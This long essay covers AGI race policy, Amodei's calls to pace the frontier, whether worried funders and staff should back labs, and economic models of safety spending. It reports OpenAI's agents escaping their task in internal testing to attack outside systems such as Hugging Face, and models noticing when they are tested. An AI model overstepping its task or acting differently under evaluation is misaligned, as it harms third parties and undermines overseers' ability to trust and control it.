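In late October 2025, the middle estimate of 89 forecasters on the website Metaculus was that a project toward AGI on the model of Manhattan or Apollo would start in November 2027, according to *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (Anthony, 2020). They gave only an 11% chance that the group that builds the first AGI will belong to a government project.

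### What the US government has done

The closest thing to the commission's proposal so far is the Genesis Mission of November 2025, which brings together 15 federal agencies, companies, universities and national laboratories. It aims to use AI for scientific research, not to build AGI. The government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* announces that the country is in a race and intends to win, and lists the mission beside faster permits for data centres and a plan to export American AI. In September 2026 President Trump ordered officials to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The government has mostly made private spending easier and let companies pay for the race.

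The US government has also held individual models back. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June order that asks developers to let the government examine top models up to 30 days before release. The scheme is officially voluntary, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models and didn't allow them back until July.

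On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight boards. Trump described it as "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says the accord tells the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

### Amodei and Huang

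Two weeks before the accord, the heads of Anthropic and Nvidia publicly took opposite sides. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had written in January that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, he called for slower growth in capabilities.

He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task. The most prominent victim was Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

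Amodei wanted every frontier developer to give outside evaluators permanent access, and companies in democracies to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with something like a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Developers would keep training models. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

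At the same San Francisco conference where Amodei repeated his appeal, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that companies should "run as fast as you can". Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reports that Huang saw no need for new regulation, since a company could wait to release a product until it knew the product was safe. Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and said that a slowdown would only benefit China.

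Huang's advice works for dangers that begin when customers start using a product. It doesn't help with the danger that had alarmed Amodei, because OpenAI's agents escaped during internal testing. Huang also has a financial interest in a race, since his company sells the chips it requires.

Amodei has a financial interest too, because he expects developers to become profitable once their training budgets stop multiplying, and an agreement to slow down could stop that growth. Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, called the appeals to slow down self-serving. He argued that warnings of danger serve as hype before a share sale, and that a slowdown could hide growth that was already weakening. His claim that there is nothing meaningful to slow down in language models is much harder to reconcile with the past year's results.

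In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but thinks his proposals all happen to favour Anthropic, which was ahead at the time. Karpf objects mainly to letting the industry regulate itself. Bank supervisors can do their job because governments require banks to admit them, while Anthropic can send its evaluators home. He also expects that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn will soon apply for jobs at the company. This is a good argument for putting the rules into law, which Amodei himself proposed in November.

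### The 14-day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still called a full pause infeasible and undesirable. But he asked for a law that would let testers block a model's release or further training, and would make developers wait before using a significantly better model to improve the next one. Parekh reports that Amodei suggested a legal wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and stopped the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve.

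Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14 days so inadequate that he was almost speechless. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to a driver in fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50 but ought to stop. He now thought that slowing to 85 was a more accurate comparison.

Häggström assumes that reaching the dangerous level would take six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, far less than the year or two Amodei had asked for in September. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, so the proposed law could come close to Amodei's target if developers didn't make up the time elsewhere.

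### The lawsuit, the bills and the talks

On 12 November the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they want the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to stop further development of the most advanced models. They cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

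By early December members of Congress had also put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None has become law. Most of the measures in the SAFE AI Act, which goes furthest on the pace of development, would not start for 18 months. The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI will probably have overtaken the best human researchers by then.

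The United States and China have agreed on much less. In September they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America (2026), no written statement from the talks includes this point.

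| Measure | What it would limit |
|---|---|
| White House accord | None of the four (spending, compute, capability growth or release); voluntary audits |
| Huang's advice | Release, as each company sees fit |
| Amodei's September plan | Capability growth |
| Amodei's proposed law | Capability growth and release |
| Public Citizen lawsuit | Capability growth at five companies |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Release of models that the regulator blocks; no binding safety standards |
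| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Release, which would need prior approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Release, and capability growth if the regulator orders it |
| US-China talks | None of the four so far |
| US export controls | China's compute |

None of these measures directly limits how much an American company may spend or how many chips it may buy. A developer that had to improve its models more slowly would still owe rent on its data centres, and it could use them to serve more customers. The lawsuit would probably affect budgets most, because a company barred from building a more advanced model has little reason to pay for the research.

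### Does restraint only help rivals?

For a single company, Trump's objection is largely right. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a pause by one laboratory would mainly change who was in the lead. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose half its lead by delaying six weeks.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delay. Investors evidently didn't expect it to lose much business, perhaps because it can keep selling its existing models. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that investors will punish any restraint.

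The argument is weaker between countries because the United States has so much more compute than China. The Decoder cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would supply only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage and calculates that the safety rules proposed so far would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%. That estimate covers tests and audits, but not a deliberate one-year delay.

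Despite the gap in compute, Chinese models are not far behind American ones. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), found that the best downloadable model, a Chinese one, was about three months behind the best that American companies sell, although those companies have stronger models they haven't released. If China kept up its pace, an American delay of a year or two would erase the lead. So the United States probably can't get the time Amodei wants by slowing down alone and still stay ahead.

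That calculation assumes that China's progress doesn't depend on America's, which is doubtful. Chinese developers have used smuggled chips, rented American hardware abroad and trained their models on the outputs of American ones. A developer that learns from the leader slows down when the leader does. If half of China's progress came from following American models, a one-year American pause would shorten the lead by about six months, not twelve. Nobody has measured the share. *America First* even asks whether the United States could slow AI progress by itself, since it is the only country able to produce a frontier model.

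Someone can fully accept the race argument without concluding that America should spend more. Doubling America's compute would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and halving China's would change the ratio between the two by the same amount. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on Anthropic's behalf that access to advanced chips was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. But tighter chip controls also give China more reason to build its own chip industry, so their effect may not last.

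The longer delays that Amodei and Häggström want would need China's agreement. In June Anthropic proposed a pause that would take effect only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped together and could check on one another, according to a summary by Fudan University. The campaign group Pause AI expects China to want such a treaty if it guarantees that everyone else stops too. China has some reason to want one, because it has far less compute and the gap is growing. But a treaty that froze development would also keep China in second place.

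## Should people who fear AGI help to pay for it?

Ben Goertzel published his $25 million budget in 2010 and regretted that nobody had given him the money. An anonymous reader commented that the lack of funding was good news, because nobody knew how to make AGI safe and more work on an AI that might improve itself would only bring the end of the world closer. Goertzel replied that it was fanciful to expect anyone to solve the safety problem through mathematics or philosophy without building AGI systems and experimenting with them. He also expected some other technology to ruin humanity unless a benevolent "AGI Nanny" prevented it.

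The reader conceded that researchers might learn something by building such systems, provided they never ran them, but argued that they would have only one chance to get it right and that no experiment could determine what goals the machine should have. Goertzel answered that he had never seen a rigorous argument that there would be only one chance.

People who fear AGI have disagreed along these lines ever since. Some have founded, financed or joined the companies closest to building it, while others think those companies are the main source of the danger.

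### If somebody will build it anyway

In the first message in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, sent in May 2015, Sam Altman proposed to Elon Musk that someone other than Google should build AI first, because he thought nobody could stop its development. A month later he proposed making safety "a first-class requirement". In November he planned bylaws requiring OpenAI to get its board's consent before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity.

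If Altman was right, a worried funder who refuses to pay only leaves the work to less careful people. But a new developer also adds to the competition. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is *r* if a typical developer builds AGI and *c* if a careful one does. The careful one has a chance *w* of getting there first, and its presence adds *d* to the risk, whoever wins, by making everyone hurry. Founding it makes the world safer only if

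*w* × (*r* − *c*) > *d*

With made-up values of 20% for *r*, 10% for *c* and 25% for *w*, the left side is 2.5 percentage points. If the extra competition adds more than that, the developer has made things worse despite being more careful.

OpenAI's founders heard an early version of this objection in January 2016, when someone whose name is blacked out in the emails warned Musk that giving AI away might increase the danger. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. Secrecy would make it harder for reckless people to copy OpenAI's work, but it wouldn't stop Google from speeding up in response.

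The history since then suggests that *d* isn't small. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", yet DeepMind's founders had also worried about catastrophic AI and had taken money from people who shared the worry. Five years later, a group of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic, which has always presented itself as the more careful company. Each new group had reason to fear a rival that, often, earlier worriers had founded or funded. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic used about three quarters of the compute used by the five largest frontier developers. Google and Meta would surely have built large models without any of this, but people who feared AGI can't claim that they only joined a race others had started.

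Altman's argument supports having one careful developer rather than several. The founders recognised this in OpenAI's Charter, where they promised to stop competing with a careful project that came close to AGI before they did, and to start helping it. OpenAI decides for itself when another project qualifies, and it still competes with Anthropic for customers, chips and staff.

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, he questioned whether people who fear AGI should race to build it. His statement, reprinted in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), said that many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to reach AGI first. Coxon thought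 that trying to solve alignment at such speed "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available".

His alternative was an agreement between American developers, which he thought the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had made more likely. He also thought that preventing a global race might take something as drastic as a temporary ban on improving models. This is a good objection, because Altman compared building AGI only with leaving it to Google. A rich or talented person could also work towards an agreement, and even one that delayed AGI by a year or two would be worth something. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July asking for ways to slow down automated AI development. But no binding agreement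 exists yet, so for now the people who say the race will go on without them are right.

The Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Dario Amodei published a call for slower progress four days after the resignation.

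### Learning about safety at the frontier

In the Charter, OpenAI's founders gave a second reason for building AGI. They wrote that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocating safety and good policy wouldn't be enough on its own. Anthropic made a similar case in a 2023 statement of its views on safety. It expected some of the worst problems to appear only in very capable models, which cost so much to train that safety researchers would need a frontier developer to provide them.

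Goertzel was at least partly right about this. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that models now know when someone is testing them and think about it, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A theorist in 2010 could have guessed this might happen, but had no such model to study.

Access to advanced models doesn't always require a share in the company that makes them. Anyone can download a model only a few months behind the best ones on sale, and METR's staff studied Anthropic from the inside without building its models. Outsiders can't study the strongest unreleased models unless a developer gives them access, which it can later withdraw. Working for a developer therefore has an advantage, but a smaller one than Anthropic could claim when few capable models were available to download.

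Working on frontier models hasn't yet produced a solution either. Nolan reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

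David Robinson raised a more basic problem with learning from experience when he left OpenAI in October. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he described how OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that this trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as systems became more capable. He wanted developers to take the kind of care that nuclear plants require.

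Robinson's objection again raises the question that divided Goertzel and his reader. Trial and error is a sensible way to learn as long as people survive the errors and can correct them. The Hugging Face attack was that kind of error. If a later failure is not, OpenAI's experience from a dozen launches may not help, because those launches tested its safeguards only against weaker systems.

OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security measures. Its recent conduct gives some support to both sides. It paused some training after its agents escaped. In late September, Jasper Jackson wrote in Transformer that OpenAI seemed right to scrap a model called Astra 6.1, though he didn't think the company should be the one to decide. But OpenAI had told reporters that on 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

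### Open Philanthropy's seat on the board

A funder who doubts that a developer will be careful can try to buy some control over it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, tried this in March 2017. It granted OpenAI $30 million, at $10 million a year for three years (*OpenAI — General Support*, Open Philanthropy, 2017). Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, would oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy received no shares.

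OpenAI had asked only about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with the larger proposal. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from OpenAI's use of the money. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than groups working only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. Open Philanthropy admitted that the chance of a very large effect was relatively small, but it was generally willing to spend a lot on such chances.

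The funder was worried about AI, yet its grant to OpenAI was eight times as large as the one it made in October of the same year to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked only on safety. The MIRI grant was $3.75 million over three years, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*.

Benjamin Ross Hoffman argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the money couldn't have mattered much to OpenAI, so it must have wanted Open Philanthropy's approval, which would mean that a respected funder of safety work was vouching for a company trying to build AGI. His inference was reasonable if OpenAI had the $1 billion its founders had announced. But its revenue for 2017 was about $33 million, and one year's payment from Open Philanthropy was nearly a third of that. The grant probably gave OpenAI that approval, as Hoffman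 feared, but it also paid for a good deal of research.

Karnofsky was one of only four directors OpenAI listed when Musk left in February 2018, along with Greg Brockman, Sutskever and Altman. By March 2019, when OpenAI announced its capped-profit partnership with rules to limit investors' influence, he was one of eight. He may have insisted on those rules, but OpenAI's lawyers or another director may equally have suggested them first.

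In a discussion called *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had reread messages from the time defended the grant. The commenter said Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. The commenter also thought critics were wrong to suppose that OpenAI might not have existed without the grant, and recalled Altman's attitude as an open invitation with no pressure to accept. Karnofsky said in a later interview that the purpose had been to help with governance at a crucial early stage. He accepted that, other things being equal, faster AI progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare.

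He left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had worked for Open Philanthropy, joined that year. In November 2023 the board used its most important power and dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat.

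The directors had the legal right to remove the chief executive, but by then OpenAI depended on its staff and Microsoft's computers. A board seat that a funder buys when a company is small may carry much less power once the company needs billions from people with other aims. OpenAI later moved further in the same direction by converting into a public benefit corporation with uncapped shares.

### Jaan Tallinn's investments

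Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, doubted the danger from AI until he spent four hours with MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, in March 2009, according to Semafor's *Co-founder of Skype invested in hot AI startups but thinks he failed*. He became an early investor in DeepMind and sat on its board. His fund joined DeepMind's second and third investment rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company, too little to block its sale to Google in 2014.

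In Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, Jaan Tallinn gives two reasons for his investments in AI laboratories. He wanted to support the teams he thought most likely to make AI safe, and he wanted a say in organisations he feared might take too much risk. Together, these reasons would justify investing in almost any AI company, careful or reckless, so a funder needs another test for when to refuse.

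In 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* criticizes eight people who worked together at OpenAI, mostly on scaling or releasing GPT-2 and GPT-3, before they founded, led or advised Anthropic. In a discussion of the paper, Tallinn later defended himself by arguing that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that without him ordinary venture capitalists would most likely have funded Anthropic from the start. A critic replied that Anthropic would have had a harder time without Tallinn and Moskovitz, and might have lost much of its support among people worried about AI. But the critic acknowledged that those people would then have lost their influence over the company.

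Tallinn's defence is plausible, given how easily other groups leaving OpenAI have raised money. But if Anthropic would have existed anyway, he deserves neither blame for adding a competitor to the race nor credit for adding a careful developer. His investment could then matter only through what he could do as a shareholder that a venture capitalist wouldn't have done, such as leaving the founders free to put safety first. That effect is likely to shrink as a company grows, and Anthropic has since sold $81.3 billion of shares to the public, more than 600 times the amount of its first round.

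An investor can also spend the profits on safety, and early shares in Anthropic have become enormously valuable. But the owner has to be able to sell them in time. Tallinn acknowledged that illiquidity was a big constraint on his philanthropy, and if AGI arrives within a year or two, money tied up in shares could come too late to help. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 eases that problem. A donor who fears AGI is still in the awkward position of having the most to give away if the company grows as fast as possible.

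An investor's intentions for his shares don't bind later owners. Sam Bankman-Fried, another early investor who spoke of AI as a danger, put about $500 million from his cryptocurrency business into Anthropic in 2022. The business collapsed that November, and its administrators later sold the shares to repay his creditors.

The headline on Semafor's article suggests that Tallinn doesn't think his approach worked. Despite his holdings, he still spoke out, signing the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

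### Should worried staff leave?

Employees contribute their work to AGI and are often paid partly in shares, so they face much the same choice as investors. On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern neural networks possible, urged employees who truly put safety first to leave the frontier developers (Bengio 2026, *Bengio*).

He wrote from experience of what he called motivated reasoning. For years he had played down colleagues' warnings because he loved his work and couldn't face that it might do harm. ChatGPT changed his mind. He granted that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public, and he didn't condemn those who stay. But he thought their safety work wasn't slowing the race, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship.

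Money can distort judgement in the same way, and people usually test for this by asking who gave some up. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. He told Mills that he therefore gained nothing by exaggerating the power of Anthropic's technology. He kept his shares in OpenAI, so he still has a financial interest in the industry, but that would hardly lead him to call for a ban on improving models. In 2017, Open Philanthropy disclosed conflicts of another kind. Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, was one of its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. She and Amodei later helped found Anthropic.

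Marks reports that more senior employees are more worried, which is the opposite of what we would expect if money made people deny the danger. Money may instead bias people's views of how useful they are. A researcher with valuable shares can admit that AI might kill everyone and still overestimate how much safer her presence makes it. Coxon saw something like this at Anthropic, where he sometimes found "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China that helped to justify pressing on. Yet he also told Mills that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, and that his complaint was about what competitive pressure would eventually make it do.

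Bengio has an interest of his own, because he runs LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that wants to build AI that is safe by design, and his appeal also sought recruits for it. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, about as much as Anthropic spends on computing in two days. LawZero, too, responds to the race by adding an AI developer whose founder thinks it will be safer than the others, though it has no shareholders and doesn't sell a rival chatbot.

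He rejected the argument that Americans have to get there before China, or one company before another, saying that none of them is ready to build AI safely. He added that Altman and Amodei had given speeches much like his to the UN Security Council the week before, but that their actions didn't match their words. That may be unfair to Amodei, who went on to delay Anthropic's next model. Both men would presumably say that the council wanted to hear from them because their companies are at the frontier. Bengio's own invitation shows that people can be heard without running a frontier company.

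The best argument for staying is that others will replace those who leave, and if only the most worried staff resign, less worried people will make the decisions about the next model. Hubinger and Marks could also confirm Coxon's account with authority because they still worked at Anthropic. But Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, which he could hardly have managed if he had stayed. A person can resign only once, though, and each further resignation will probably have less effect.

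Joe Benton took a middle course when he left Anthropic's safety team in late August to evaluate developers from outside, at METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He also thinks Anthropic was partly lucky not to have had an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack. If so, the companies' safety records can't yet show which of them is more careful, and a funder who backed Anthropic shouldn't take much credit for its better record.

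### What would show that a funder helped?

In 2017, Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did. Before renewing the grant, it would also ask whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing risk, or was at least becoming one with Open Philanthropy's help. These were sensible questions, but answering them requires knowing what OpenAI would have done without Karnofsky. The commenter who defended the grant wrote that this kind of influence is very hard to establish on any board, and wasn't sure how much anyone could legally disclose.

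Funders can't learn much about whether their money reduced the risk by waiting to see if a catastrophe happens. If a funder cut the risk from 10% to 9%, the outcome would be the same in 99 cases out of 100, and nobody could identify the one that changed. Smaller incidents are more common, but few have been serious, and the companies that look hardest for them may report the most.

A company's decisions are better evidence of whether safety-minded funders influence it. Suppose the minutes of a board meeting showed that managers planned to release a model in March, that a director appointed by such a funder objected, and that the company held the model back until June, losing a known amount of revenue. The objection would have made a concrete difference, and the lost revenue would show that the company hadn't already wanted to wait. The case would be stronger still if rivals then adopted the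 same precaution. If they released their own models sooner to take the customers, the delay might have done little good.

Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's early years came out through Musk's lawsuit. Funders could create a better record without going to court by writing down, before they pay, who else is likely to provide the money, what they expect the developer to do without them, and which decisions they hope to change. After several years, they could publish what they wrote together with the board's records.

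## How much should be spent on making AGI safe?

When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it couldn't say how much risk the money would remove. Anyone who sets a budget for safety research has the same problem. Economists have a standard way to estimate the value of removing a risk, but nobody knows what removing the risk from AGI would cost. Recommended budgets run from nothing to more than a fifth of national income.

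### The price of a 1% risk

Charles Jones asked in an earlier paper whether the benefits of AI were worth the danger. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), he assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer.

US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that price, removing a 1% risk of death is worth

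1% × $10 million = $100,000

for each person. That is more than a year's GDP per person, which is about $85,000, but people could pay it over many years. If the danger will come within two decades, the cost is $5,000 a year, or roughly 6% of GDP.

Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a death rate of around 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit it, mostly by avoiding shops, offices and each other. He admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. The comparison is also weak because people who stayed at home in 2020 were protecting themselves. Nobody can buy AI safety only for themselves, so people may spend far less on it than it is worth to them.

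### Jones's model

The $100,000 is what a person would pay to be certain of removing the whole risk. Jones's model adds an estimate of how much risk money can remove. In a slightly simplified notation,

risk = δ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)<sup>*k*</sup>]

Here δ is the risk of extinction if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that money could ever remove, and *k* is total spending, measured in years of GDP. ξ is the effectiveness of spending, defined as the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate.

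| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending (δ) | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share that money can remove (φ) | 50% | 0–100% |
| Effectiveness of a year's GDP (ξ) | 50% | 0–99% |
| Years until the danger arrives (*T*) | 10 | 5–20 |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |

In the baseline, spending a whole year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%, and no amount of spending could bring it below 0.5%. The baseline sets the value of future generations at zero.

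Jones calculates that the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. If the initial risk is 0.5% instead of 1%, the budget falls to 8.3%. Halving the value of a life has the same effect, because the budget depends on the product of the two. The best budget is 16.9% a year with five years to prepare and 10.2% with twenty. Caring about one future generation as large as today's population raises the budget from 15.8% to 29.5%.

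The best budget is zero when

ξ × *T* × *WTP* < 1

where *WTP*, the willingness to pay, is the value of removing all the removable risk, again in years of GDP. In ten years' time, an average 40-year-old's remaining life will be worth about 120 years of consumption in today's terms. Half of a 1% risk to that life is worth 0.6 years of GDP, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk, the removable share or the effectiveness were a fifth as large, the left side would be 0.6 and the planner would spend nothing.

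Jones then ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges in the table. He repeated the exercise giving some weight to future people, and again with risks of up to 10%.

| Simulation | Average budget (share of GDP) | Runs with at least 1% of GDP | Runs with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline ranges | 8.1% | 65% | 33% |
| One future generation counts | 18.4% | 84% | 15% |
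| Risk of up to 10% | 20.7% | 87% | 13% |

In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said the right amount was at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. In slides for an August 2025 talk, he had called a lower figure, $100 billion a year, straightforward to justify.

### A mismatch in the units

The baseline result fails a simple check. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, reduces the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, so a planner shouldn't pay $85,000 for it. Yet spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to about one and a half years' GDP, and spending beyond the first year's GDP reduces the risk by less per dollar.

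The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of consumption, so it counts lives ten times too much relative to the money spent on saving them. With both in the same units, *T* drops out of the condition for zero spending, the left side becomes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the best baseline budget is zero. By a rough calculation, this correction would make the best budget zero in more than four-fifths of the simulated runs instead of a third. The August slides use the same formulas, and Gilson's article repeats the 8% average.

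The $100,000 figure still holds because it doesn't depend on the model. The correction also doesn't show that society should spend nothing, because Jones chose the 50% effectiveness for illustration. Even if 50% were accurate for spending a whole year's GDP, it would be a poor guide to what the first few billion dollars could do, when the most promising research is still unfunded.

It is more useful to start with a budget and work out how much it would have to lower the risk of extinction to be worth its cost. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. A programme costing $1 billion would then be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by one chance in 3.4 million, which a good programme could plausibly do. A year of spending at 1% of GDP, or $310 billion, would have to lower it by about one chance in 11,000. Whether it would is much harder to judge, because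 nobody has tried to spend even a hundredth of that amount on safety in a year.

### What Growiec and Prettner's planner would pay

Growiec and Prettner also calculate a willingness to pay, but for removing the risk completely. One of their low-risk cases combines a 1% chance that everyone dies as soon as AI takes over with a 1% chance that an AI whose goals are good at first causes extinction 50 years later. With γ at 1, the planner would permanently give up at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid both. The share is 25% at the paper's usual discount rate of 3% and with AI raising growth to 30% a year. It is 87.5% for avoiding a 10% risk of immediate extinction, but only about 1% if the risk builds up gradually and never exceeds one in a million a year.

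In an economy growing by 30% a year, people who gave up 25% of their consumption would live about as well as they otherwise would have a year earlier. Most people would probably accept being a year behind to avoid those two risks. Giving up 25% of consumption today, before any of that growth, would be much harder.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in safety is "colossal". Their calculation alone can't establish this, because they price perfect safety without asking whether anyone can supply it. A patient might give everything she owns for a cure, but a hospital can't use that to decide how much to spend on a drug that may not work. Jones's model at least includes how effective the spending would be, though that number is a guess.

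### Finding something to fund

Funders have had trouble spending even the much smaller sums they already have. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), staff time is the main limit on how much it can do. It has tried to speed up by making bigger grants with fewer approvals. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. It still expects to turn down many good proposals.

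A Coefficient grantmaker wrote in a 2026 recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that a new recruit would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. With one fewer hire, that money would usually go unspent for another year. Some of the projects Coefficient most wanted, such as a credible scorecard of AI companies, had attracted no good applications, so staff had to work out what was missing, find a founder and help set up the organisation. This takes far more time per dollar than answering applications.

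One commenter on the post found this hard to believe. He named five existing groups, including METR and Apollo, that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. He had also been a temporary evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Jaan Tallinn's grant programme. People there with less experience than Coefficient seemed to want directed millions of dollars after a month or two of research. He asked why Coefficient couldn't do the same if that worked.

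The grantmaker replied that some groups were trying to depend less on Coefficient, some were waiting for staff to review them, and some could use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard. The last reason shows that the shortage depends partly on where a funder sets its standard. A philanthropist with a limited fortune should reject a good project if the money could do more elsewhere, whereas a government that values lives at $10 million should fund anything whose benefits exceed its costs. By the earlier calculation, $50 million for the five groups would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by one chance in 68 million.

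### When to spend a fixed fortune

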